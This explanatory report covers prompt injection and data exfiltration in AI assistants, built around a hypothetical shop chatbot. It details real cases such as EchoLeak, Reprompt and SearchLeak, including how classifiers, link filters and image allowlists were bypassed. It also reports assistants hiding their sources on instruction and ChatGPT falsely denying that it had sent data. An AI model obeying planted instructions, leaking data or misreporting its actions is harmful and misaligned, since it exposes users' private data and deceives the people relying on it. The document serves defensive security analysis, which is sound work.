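In 2022, the typical attacker was a user trying to make a chatbot misbehave. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, which targets the user instead. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on the page that the user could not see.

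Greshake and colleagues listed other ways to deliver an injection, including emails, public code repositories and text that a user copies from a website. They compared a model's reading untrusted text to a computer's running an unknown program. These attacks are easier than ordinary hacking in one respect, because an attacker may only need to state a goal and the model can work out the steps.

They also foresaw that an injection could outlast the conversation. If a product has a memory, the model may save the instruction there and read it again the next day. An email assistant that reads and sends messages could pass the instruction on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine.

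Brodt and colleagues build on this with the concept of promptware, malicious software that consists of a prompt. They divide an attack into seven stages. To illustrate these stages, suppose the shop's assistant now keeps notes on each customer and can hand cases to a second assistant in the warehouse.

| Stage | What happens | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | A search returns the competitor's review |
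| Privilege escalation | The model disregards its safety training or the developer's rules | The assistant drops the rule that a refund needs a reason |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what it can reach | The assistant lists its tools |
| Persistence | The instruction survives the conversation | The assistant copies it into the customer's notes |
| Command and control | The attacker supplies new instructions | The competitor edits the review, and the assistant reads it again |
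| Lateral movement | The instruction reaches other systems or people | The warehouse assistant receives it with a case |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | The shop pays out refunds |

An attack can skip or merge stages. The competitor in the first example needed only the first and the last. With persistence, deleting the review no longer removes the instruction, so someone at the shop also has to search the customer notes. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 OWASP list likewise warns that an injection stored in a document collection affects every later interaction that reads it.

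Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and incidents involving products in use. They found that early attacks covered three stages and recent ones up to five. Their paper gives two different counts of those that covered at least four stages, 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. Either count shows that long attacks are possible, but each added stage is another point at which an attack can fail, because the model's output is random. If each stage of a five-stage attack succeeded half the time, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time.

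### How often injections succeed

The largest measurements come from public competitions in which anyone can try to make an agent break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that tested direct and indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one that tested only indirect attacks, on agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer.

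| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

In the earlier competition, indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make the agent carry out a forbidden action, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. On these figures, the shop is at greater risk from attacks hidden in reviews than from attacks sent directly by customers.

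In the later competition, every model failed at least sometimes, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the earlier 27.1% to show that models have become many times safer, because they were calculated differently. The earlier report gives an average of 12.7% over all attacks, but only 3.4% of its attempts succeeded, so its averages must be based on a unit other than the single attempt. Per attempt, the two competitions had almost the same success rate. Even that comparison is loose, because the models, tasks and participants were different, and a per-attempt rate falls when participants submit many half-finished ideas.

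Comparisons within one competition are more reliable. In the later competition, the weakest model failed 17 times as often as the strongest, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open Chinese model, but on none of the closed models. Some general strategies, however, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and a developer today would probably use a newer model.

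Low success rates for known attacks can also mislead developers into thinking a product is safe. Ye and colleagues tested agents that had access to a file of secrets and had to summarise a web page. An ordinary injection on the page told the agent to send the file to an outside server, and it succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases on all models but one. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

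### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again, and the chance of at least one success then grows as it did with the requests for a computer program. For the best and worst results of the 2026 report, again assuming independent attempts, it is:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

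*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested models with a selection of attacks from a competition and measured how repeated attempts raised the share of forbidden behaviours triggered at least once. After 10 attempts, the share was close to 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the competition. Attacks selected for such a test are stronger than a beginner's, so the results show what a skilled attacker can expect.

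With an indirect injection, the attacker does not have to make each attempt himself. The competitor writes one review, and the assistant reads it whenever a customer asks about the kettle. If the assistant retrieves the review in 400 conversations and each has a 0.5% chance of going wrong, the shop can expect two wrong refunds. The chance of at least one is 87%, again assuming independent outcomes. A clumsy review might fail all 400 times, but the competitor can post several and see which ones get his friends a refund.

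### Demonstrations and real attacks

A demonstration can show that a product has a weakness without showing whether criminals exploit it. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research by Nassi and others, who tested an assistant and found that an emailed invitation could reveal a person's location, extract data and switch on a boiler. The 36 cases in *The Promptware Kill Chain* include both studies like this and incidents, so the number of stages may be growing partly because researchers have become more ambitious.

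For its 2026 top ten list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti, which sells security testing. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone. It stayed in first place because security practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter.

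The counts could be too high or too low. A vulnerability database may include flaws that no criminal has ever exploited, while a successful injection may leave little to report. In the shop's records, the competitor's attack would appear as a search for reviews followed by a refund within the limit, and an employee reading them would probably conclude that the assistant had given a generous refund. David C writes that people regularly report injection attacks on systems that use generative AI, which is compatible with a modest share of all incidents. None of this evidence gives the rate at which real attacks succeed. The competition results can't supply it either, because they measure how well attacks work and not how many people try them.

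Some failures in use have happened without an attacker. For example, Greshake and colleagues mention that text retrieved from the web made a chatbot hostile to its users in early 2023.

### Unsolvable, or tolerable

David C's argument that prompt injection may never go away rests on how current models work. It is strong for those models, because a model that computes its output from one sequence of tokens cannot guarantee that it will never follow instructions in a given part of that sequence, but it doesn't prove that every possible model has this problem. Zverev and colleagues concede that experiments cannot show that separating instructions from data is impossible, and they expect more progress from new architectures than from prompts or further training.

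The case for training is that a complete solution may be unnecessary. A failure rate of 0.5% under attack by motivated people is low, and the much higher rates of other models suggest that makers can reduce it. Ye and colleagues object that training against known attacks has to be repeated for each new one. They also argue that a model trained to treat requests to send files as suspect will do the same when a user really wants a file sent. The shop's assistant, for example, might become suspicious of every mention of a refund. Their results support the first objection, since models that resisted the ordinary injection failed against a new style, but they did not measure the second problem.

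Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends mostly on what the assistant can do. With a 20-euro limit, two wrong refunds in 400 conversations cost the shop at most 40 euros. At the 8.5% rate, 34 wrong refunds would cost at most 680 euros, which the shop could still bear. If the same assistant could email customer records to any address, one successful injection might expose all of them, and a rate of 0.5% would be far too high. David C recommends that developers who cannot accept the remaining risk consider not using a language model for the task. OWASP tells developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can then do. The more optimistic view of training is therefore reasonable for the shop's assistant, but much less so for an agent with broad access.

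A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would solve only part of the shop's problem. The competitor could drop the command from his review and write, falsely, that every kettle he bought had a cracked lid and that the shop had refunded him in full each time. Those claims are data, which the assistant is supposed to take into account.

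## How products expose data

A false review can cost a shop a few refunds. If the shop's AI assistant can also send information to outsiders, a planted instruction can expose customers' private data, and the shop can't take back a leaked address the way it can recover a wrong payment. Products also expose data without being attacked, for example when a search returns documents the user isn't allowed to read or a company leaves its logs open to the internet.

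### What can leak

Anything in the context window can end up in a product's output, and so can anything its tools can fetch.

| Kind of data | Example in the shop | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The permitted topics and the refund limit | The shop, usually only slightly |
| Uploaded files | A photo of a receipt with part of a card number | The customer |
| Retrieved company documents | Supplier prices stored next to the returns policy | The shop |
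| Conversation history and memory | A complaint, and notes from earlier chats | The customer |
| Other users' records | Another buyer's order and address | People who may never have used the assistant |
| Credentials | The key that opens the order database | Everyone with a record in the database |

Stolen credentials do the most damage, because someone with the key to the order database can copy every record without the assistant. The key doesn't have to be in the context window, because the order lookup is an ordinary program that can hold the key and return only the order. The lookup can also protect other customers' records if it takes the customer's identity from her login rather than from the model's tool call. Adding a search by date and town for customers who have lost their order number would undo this protection.

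A leaked system prompt is the least serious kind of exposure if it contains no secrets. The model has to read the prompt to follow it, and telling it never to repeat the text only makes repetition less likely. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), Yu, Wu and colleagues extracted the system prompt from about 97% of the custom GPTs they tested. Newer models may resist better, but no developer can be sure that a model will never reveal its prompt.

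The shop should therefore write its prompt as if customers could read it. A discount code in the prompt could become public as soon as one customer extracts it. Revealing the 20-euro refund limit does no harm if the refund program enforces it. If the limit is only in the prompt, a dishonest customer who reads it learns which rule to argue against. A leak is more serious for someone whose whole product is a well-written prompt on a platform, because a competitor can copy the prompt.

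### The three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection. The product has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it has an exfiltration channel, meaning any way to send data to an outsider. Web requests, images that load from the internet, and links that the user might click are all such channels.

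The shop's assistant meets the first two conditions because it looks up orders and reads reviews by strangers. Suppose its chat window can also display pictures of products. To show a picture, the customer's browser requests it from the web address the assistant gives. In his review, the competitor instructs the assistant to show a picture from his server and to include the customer's name and street in the picture's address. When her browser requests the picture, the competitor reads her details in his server's log, while she sees at most a broken image.

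Let U be the event that the attacker's text enters the context window, F that the model follows it, S that private data is within the model's reach, and O that the data gets out. Then

P(theft) = P(U) × P(F | U) × P(S | U, F) × P(O | U, F, S)

Training the model lowers only the second factor, and nobody knows how to reduce it to zero. The other three factors correspond to Willison's conditions. Ordinary software can set any of those three to zero, and multiplying all four factors then gives zero.

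| Condition the shop removes | How it could do this | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | It keeps order records out of any conversation in which the assistant reads reviews | The customer needs a second chat for her refund |
| Untrusted text | It stops the assistant from reading reviews | The assistant can't say whether other buyers had cracked lids |
| Exfiltration channel | The chat window loads pictures only from the shop's server and shows no outside links | Very little |

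Removing access to order records does not protect an address that the customer types into the chat. Closing the channel is the cheapest change for the shop, but it works only if the shop has found every route by which data can leave. None of the three changes necessarily prevents other damage. For example, the competitor's review could still lead to inflated refunds after the channel is closed, because inflating a refund doesn't require sending data to anyone.

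Willison lists 14 products in which researchers found this type of weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route attackers could use to send data out. Vendors can't do this when users connect tools from different sources themselves. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. For example, a connector for the programming site GitHub could read private code and public error reports, which anyone can write, and could publish changes that outsiders could see.

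The best models rarely followed planted instructions in public competitions, so Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions is too strong for them. But even a rare success here gives the competitor a customer's address.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that searches the user's mailbox, files and team chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that one email from outside could make Copilot send out confidential data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they did it.

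Even if the employee never opened the email, Copilot's retrieval system could put it into the context window along with internal documents when she later asked a question about her work. The researchers had covered many ordinary office topics in the email to make retrieval more likely. Following the email's instructions, Copilot took the most sensitive item it could find in the context and put it in the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data out.

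Microsoft had several safeguards against such an attack, and the researchers got past each of them:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text. It missed the email because the instructions seemed to be meant for a human reader and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so it passed the data on.
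- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia thinks an email from outside the company should not be able to refer to the company's internal data at all. Such a rule would not depend on recognising suspicious wording, which the classifier failed to do.

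Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to steal data from a product in use. Willison's list of earlier cases contradicts this, and Willison describes EchoLeak as "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that EchoLeak was the first such flaw in a widely used product to require no particular action from the victim and place no restriction on which data could leak.

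Microsoft's response seems to have been slower than Reddy and Gujral's description of emergency patches suggests. By their timeline, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January, the first repairs came in April, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025. Customers had nothing to install, and according to Ravia, their administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to strip images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, which closes the exfiltration channel. They add that Microsoft reportedly gave companies a way to keep untrusted outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

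SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

### Reprompt in Copilot Personal

A link to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, could contain a question, which Copilot answered as soon as the page opened. Varonis' *Reprompt* explains how the company's researchers used this feature to steal data. When the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in her session as if she had typed it.

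The prompt leaked data by making Copilot open a web page on the attacker's server with the victim's personal details in the address. Microsoft had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such requests, but it checked only the first one, so the researchers had Copilot make each request twice. The attacker's server could then reply with a new instruction based on the data it had just received. For example, it could request the victim's location first and then a summary of her last conversation. The exchange continued even after she closed the tab.

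Better separation of instructions from data would not have prevented the first step. The attacker's text arrived as the user's own message, so a model that followed instructions only from its user would still have followed it. In the product, only the software that accepted the link could have detected that the user had not written the prompt.

Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The flaw did not affect business customers with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis does not say whether anyone used the attack against real victims.

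### A hidden route out of ChatGPT

ChatGPT can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in an isolated environment that OpenAI cut off from the internet. Custom GPTs can legitimately send data to outside services, but ChatGPT first shows the user what it will send and where, and asks for approval.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code* (2026) describes a route that bypassed this approval. The environment could not open web pages, but it could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which finds the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. A request for an unfamiliar name travels through other servers until it reaches one that the name's owner controls, so anyone who can choose the name can hide a little data in it. The owner can also hide data in the reply, and the researchers used this to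 run commands inside the environment.

An attacker still had to get instructions into the conversation. He could publish them as a supposedly useful prompt for people to copy, or build them into a custom GPT. The researchers built a GPT that posed as a personal doctor and gave it a file of lab results containing a patient's name. The GPT assessed the results as expected, while the researchers' server received the name and the assessment. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it incorrectly answered that it had not, and nothing in the conversation indicated that data had left.

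The theft of the assessment shows that an attacker doesn't need whole documents. A model can condense a long contract or medical file into a few sentences that are more valuable to the attacker than most of the original. Those sentences are also short enough to send through a channel that carries very little data.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026. It is unknown whether anyone had exploited the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*.

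### Later cases, to December 2026

Similar weaknesses kept appearing after these repairs. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that made Microsoft 365 Copilot's search function look through an employee's emails, files and calendar and send out what it found, including security codes for other accounts. A filter turned dangerous parts of an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the attacker's image by then. Microsoft's search engine Bing, an approved address, passed the request on, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

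Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a second way to run a prompt from a link in Copilot Personal. The researchers found it by asking Copilot why such links could not work. Copilot's explanation mentioned an undocumented setting, which worked when they tried it. In their tests, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. They could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory through a web page that the user asked it to summarise. Varonis says such instructions persist "forever", but also that users can delete them in the settings. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it in August 2026, so consumers remained exposed for seven months after the Reprompt repair.

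Atlassian's and Meta's assistants have had the same problem as Microsoft's. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that one crafted link could make the workplace assistant Rovo leak company data until Atlassian fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes how NebuSec researchers used a malicious web page to reach conversations, stored memories and login credentials in Meta's personal assistant. They stayed within a single user's virtual machine and did not reach other people's data.

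OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT users with very sensitive data, which restricts connections to outside services. Check Point bypassed it using pop-up windows that could escape the isolated preview of a web page, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

The newest case is ReLeak, a set of three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published them on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one route used an image that Bing fetched, and another used addresses inside documents that Copilot generated and Microsoft's own systems then processed. The third led out of the environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft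 patched all three between September and November.

| Case | What the victim did | Route out | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Image, passed on by Teams | None, according to Microsoft |
| Reprompt | Clicked a link | Web page that Copilot opened | Not reported |
| ChatGPT's code environment | Pasted a prompt or used a malicious GPT | DNS requests | Unknown |
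| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Image, passed on by Bing | None, according to Microsoft's record |
| CoSnitch | Clicked a link | Web page that Copilot opened | None, according to Microsoft and Varonis |
| Meta Muse | Had the assistant export a web page | Outgoing requests that a monitor failed to stop | None known |
| ReLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Image, generated document or code environment | None known to the finders |

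Data keeps leaking through the same kinds of route because each repair closed one channel but the product still combined private data with untrusted text. Microsoft had to deal with a relay through Teams in 2025 and with relays through Bing twice in 2026. A list of approved addresses protects data only if no service on it will fetch an address that someone else chose.

### Exposure without an attacker

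Some products expose data without anyone injecting an instruction. A retrieval system usually searches its own copy of a company's documents. If the copy doesn't record who may read each document, or if the software doesn't check those permissions before each search, the assistant may show a warehouse worker the managers' salaries. The copy can also be out of date. In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could still return code from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories that their owners had since made private, because Bing had kept copies of the code from when it was public.

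An assistant can also process material that a company has tried to exclude. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a software error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails with a confidentiality label in users' Sent and Drafts folders. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, but companies had relied on the labels to keep these emails out of Copilot.

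Users sometimes publish conversations without realising how many people can find them. In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about mental health and other intimate subjects. The users had ticked a box that made a shared chat discoverable, so the software worked as designed. OpenAI soon removed the option, calling it a short-lived experiment.

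Logs are another weak point because they collect what many users have written. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese model maker DeepSeek that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The mistake was unrelated to how language models work, but a log of conversations contains far more private detail than a log of clicks on a returns page. If the shop stores every conversation to look for misuse, it creates a similar target for attackers.

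These four cases involved real people's data, whereas the demonstrations of EchoLeak and its successors used test accounts. The four cases show that the data could be read, but not that anyone with bad intentions read it.

### Data collection in app stores

A product can also pass data to an outside company in normal use. Many custom GPTs use "Actions", connections through which ChatGPT sends parts of a conversation to a third party's service. In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (2024), Jaff, Wu and colleagues examined about 119,000 GPTs and nearly 2,600 Actions. Some Actions collected information that OpenAI prohibited, such as passwords. Only 5.8% of the Actions had privacy policies that clearly disclosed what they collected.

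When one GPT uses several Actions, they share a context window, so data meant for one can reach another. The researchers estimated that this exposed up to 9.5 times as much data to an Action as it would have received alone. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a delivery company and an advertising service. The advertising service needs only a product name, but the customer's address is in the same conversation, and the model could include it in a tool call to that service.

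These figures describe the data Actions were set up to receive and are not evidence that operators misused it. They also date from 2024, and the plugins replacing custom GPTs can connect to outside apps too, so the study would be worth repeating.

### What demonstrations reveal about frequency

The demonstrations show that data theft was possible in particular products at particular times. They give little evidence of how often such theft happens or how reliably the attacks work. A model's output is random, but Ravia, Varonis and Check Point do not report how many of their attempts succeeded. A video of one successful attack does not show whether it works every time or once in 50 attempts.

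Researchers also test some products more than others. The research from Aim Labs, Varonis and Check Point comes from companies that sell security products, and a flaw in Copilot or ChatGPT attracts far more attention than one in a small shop's assistant. The many Microsoft cases may therefore be due to the effort researchers put into Copilot and the amount of data it can reach. Small products could be safer because they hold less data, or less safe because fewer researchers test them.

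Severity scores don't fill this gap because they rate how bad an attack could be. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, scores the flaw 7.5 and lists no user interaction, although the attack that Varonis describes needs a click. It also includes a statistical forecast of a 0.5% probability that someone would exploit the flaw within 30 days, though Microsoft had already repaired it.

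Some reports that nobody exploited a flaw are better evidence than others. A finder who knows of no victims has usually seen only its own tests and perhaps its customers' systems. Varonis points out that the request that sends data out in CoSnitch looks like a request for any other page Copilot opens, so a victim's company would probably not notice it. Microsoft runs the servers and can search its own records, so the entry "Exploited:No" in its CoSnitch advisory is better evidence. But Microsoft doesn't explain in the advisory how it checked, and it has an interest in reporting no exploitation. Estimating how often such theft happens would require counting, from those server records, how many conversations sent data to unfamiliar addresses and how many of those requests the users had wanted.

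## Model output that other software obeys

When the competitor's review exposed a customer's address, the assistant only wrote text. The customer's browser sent the data by requesting a picture from a URL in the assistant's answer. Databases, payment programs and command lines also act on text that reaches them in the right format. An answer that would only look odd in a chat window can therefore cause them to delete a record or pay the wrong person.

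### Improper output handling

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this fault as failing to adequately validate and clean a model's output before passing it to other software. Users can influence the output through their prompts, so OWASP compares the fault to giving them indirect access to additional functions.

Suppose the shop's chat window inserts the assistant's answers directly into the web page. Web pages can contain small programs, called scripts, which the browser runs. If text in one of the kettle reviews causes the assistant to include a script in its answer, the customer's browser runs it while she is logged in, and the script can read any data the page can access. This can happen even if the assistant has no tools. The shop can prevent it by having the chat window convert the special characters in every answer, so that the browser displays the script as text.

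In 2024, DeepSeek's chat page could run a script that its model had written. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration in which such a script could read the token that kept the user logged in, which may be all an attacker needs to take over an account.

OWASP also warns against passing output straight to a command line, or using it unchecked in a database query, a file path or an email. According to Invicti, the entry fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 list but grew in scope. It now includes software that automatically loads outside resources named in an answer, as the customer's browser did with the picture.

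### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output trigger damaging actions, whatever caused the output. It arises when a product has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. For example, the shop might buy a refund tool from a payment company that can also edit customer accounts.

| What is excessive | In the shop | Repair |
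|---|---|---|
| Functions | The refund tool can also change a customer's bank details | Use a tool that only issues refunds |
| Permissions | The tool logs in to the payment system as an administrator | Let it log in with the right to refund the current customer's orders and nothing else |
| Autonomy | New bank details take effect at once | Have the customer confirm the change first |

A planted review could then make the assistant replace the customer's bank details with the competitor's, so her next refund would go to him. Removing the editing function or the administrator's rights would prevent this regardless of what the model wrote, while a confirmation would help only if the customer read it.

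This tool call would name a real tool and a well-formed account number, so it would pass a format check. The fault is that the assistant could change bank details at all. In the script example, the assistant had only the access it needed, but the web page used its text without checking it. Some faults belong to both categories. OWASP's examples of excessive agency include a tool that should run one specific command but accepts others, which is also a failure to check the model's output.

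Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, a move supported by both the practitioners' votes and the incident data. Model output can also cause damage without an attacker. Invicti reports that practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data. One reason OWASP gives is that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it triggers a tool call.

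### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example, which Hardy published in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also contained the billing file. A user told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

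The paper also gives a formal definition. A privilege (o, r) is a right r over an object o, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds. A user U turns a program D into a confused deputy if

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of a request from U.

In the shop, o is the customer's account and r is the right to change it. The assistant has this right, but the competitor doesn't. He puts his request in a review, and the assistant responds with a valid tool call. The payment system receives a permitted command with the shop's own credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this problem as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use.

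*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways an agent differs from the compiler. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are partly random. Its authority comes from a chain of people, companies and programs. The harmful request is hidden in a document, an email or a tool's reply, while the compiler's user gave it the command directly.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from an email.

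An agent can become a confused deputy without an injection. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. She is logged in under her own name but has no right to see the personnel database. The agent does, because it needs the database for administrative work. If it answers using its own permissions instead of hers, it gives her access the company never granted. Ranking instructions by source, as OpenAI does, doesn't help here because the request does come from the user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that models generally aren't trained to question a user's authority.

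A public chatbot very similar to the shop's assistant had a flaw of this kind. Sumit Shah found it and reported it in November 2025, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarise the report. The chatbot took an order number from the user's message and looked up the order without checking whose it was, so Shah could obtain other customers' email and delivery addresses by asking for them. The order numbers consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million, and the chatbot didn't limit how many a person could try. An ordinary web form connected to the same lookup would have leaked the same addresses. The lookup should have checked each order against the customer's login.

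### Permission for a tool and permission for a use

Many developers rely on a framework, a ready-made package for building agents, for the code that carries a tool call from the model to the tool. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. He looked for whether any of them checks the actual values in a tool call before running the tool, and blocks the call if the check fails.

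All three packages limit which tools the model can use, but none checks by default whether a particular use is allowed. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the model's values have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the access key's rights, but within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may make further checks, which the audit did not cover.

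Suppose the shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a bank account. The assistant could use it to send 15 euros to the customer or to the competitor. Both calls use the same tool and have the same form, so permission to use the tool covers both. To tell them apart, a program needs the customer's account number. It can't rely on the model for that number, because the model has read the competitor's review.

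To test the default behaviour, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared, unauthorised tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call on a simulated payment system, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. He didn't run the test on Stripe's toolkit, which also lacked the check. A script stood in for the model, so these results don't measure how often attacks on real products succeed.

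Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models produced such calls in a companion benchmark. The attack presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The test environment prevented the attempts from having any real effect.

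In a separate comparison of attack wording, Mistral Large attempted the action in 3% of trials when the planted instruction was crude and in 46% when it seemed to be part of the task. One person wrote all the cases for this comparison, so other attacks could produce very different rates. Mellafe Zuvic suspects that products with many users tend to run on cheaper models. That would make the higher average more relevant to a shop, but he has no data on which models companies use.

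Whether the missing check is the frameworks' fault is debatable. A general-purpose package has no record of which bank accounts a shop has verified, so the developer has to supply that information. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three frameworks. He describes the gap as a design that leaves this responsibility to the developer. But developers often keep defaults without thinking about them, as with the map plugin in the divorce counselling application. A framework could block any tool that moves money until the developer has written a rule for it.

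Mellafe Zuvic's program ScopeGate enforces such rules by comparing each call with a list of permitted tools, values and amounts that the model can't change. It can also require a key that prevents duplicate payments. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that kept adapting its attempts, and it allowed ten legitimate calls. An earlier version accepted a refund amount that wasn't a number, because the test for whether the amount exceeded the limit came out false.

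ScopeGate would not have stopped the first attack on the shop, in which a review raised a refund from 15 euros to 20, because the money went to the right customer and the amount was within the limit. The shop could set a fixed refund for each kind of damage, but if it lets the assistant decide how much to refund for a cracked lid, no rule can detect that 20 euros was wrong.

### Databases and program code

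Some products let the model write database queries. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined web applications built on LangChain that worked this way and found them highly vulnerable. A visitor could ask in ordinary words for the contents of the user table, and the model would translate the request into a correct query. The application then ran the query with a database login that had access to every table. The visitor's message contained no SQL, so a filter for SQL commands would not have caught it.

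Attackers could also plant text in the database. In one example, a false record made the chatbot tell later visitors that there were no job postings. Instructing the chatbot never to delete or change data was not a reliable defence.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, though they did not try to improve the attacks. The attack wordings from 2023 are probably obsolete. A database login that can read and delete everything is still dangerous, because a newer model may follow a different wording or write a wrong query.

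OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. These work well when the developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as an order number. But in Tursio's product, which translates questions about company data into queries, the model has to write the query itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore recommend that the software analyse the finished query and reject destructive operations. They also recommend a read-only database login and a list of the tables it may use.

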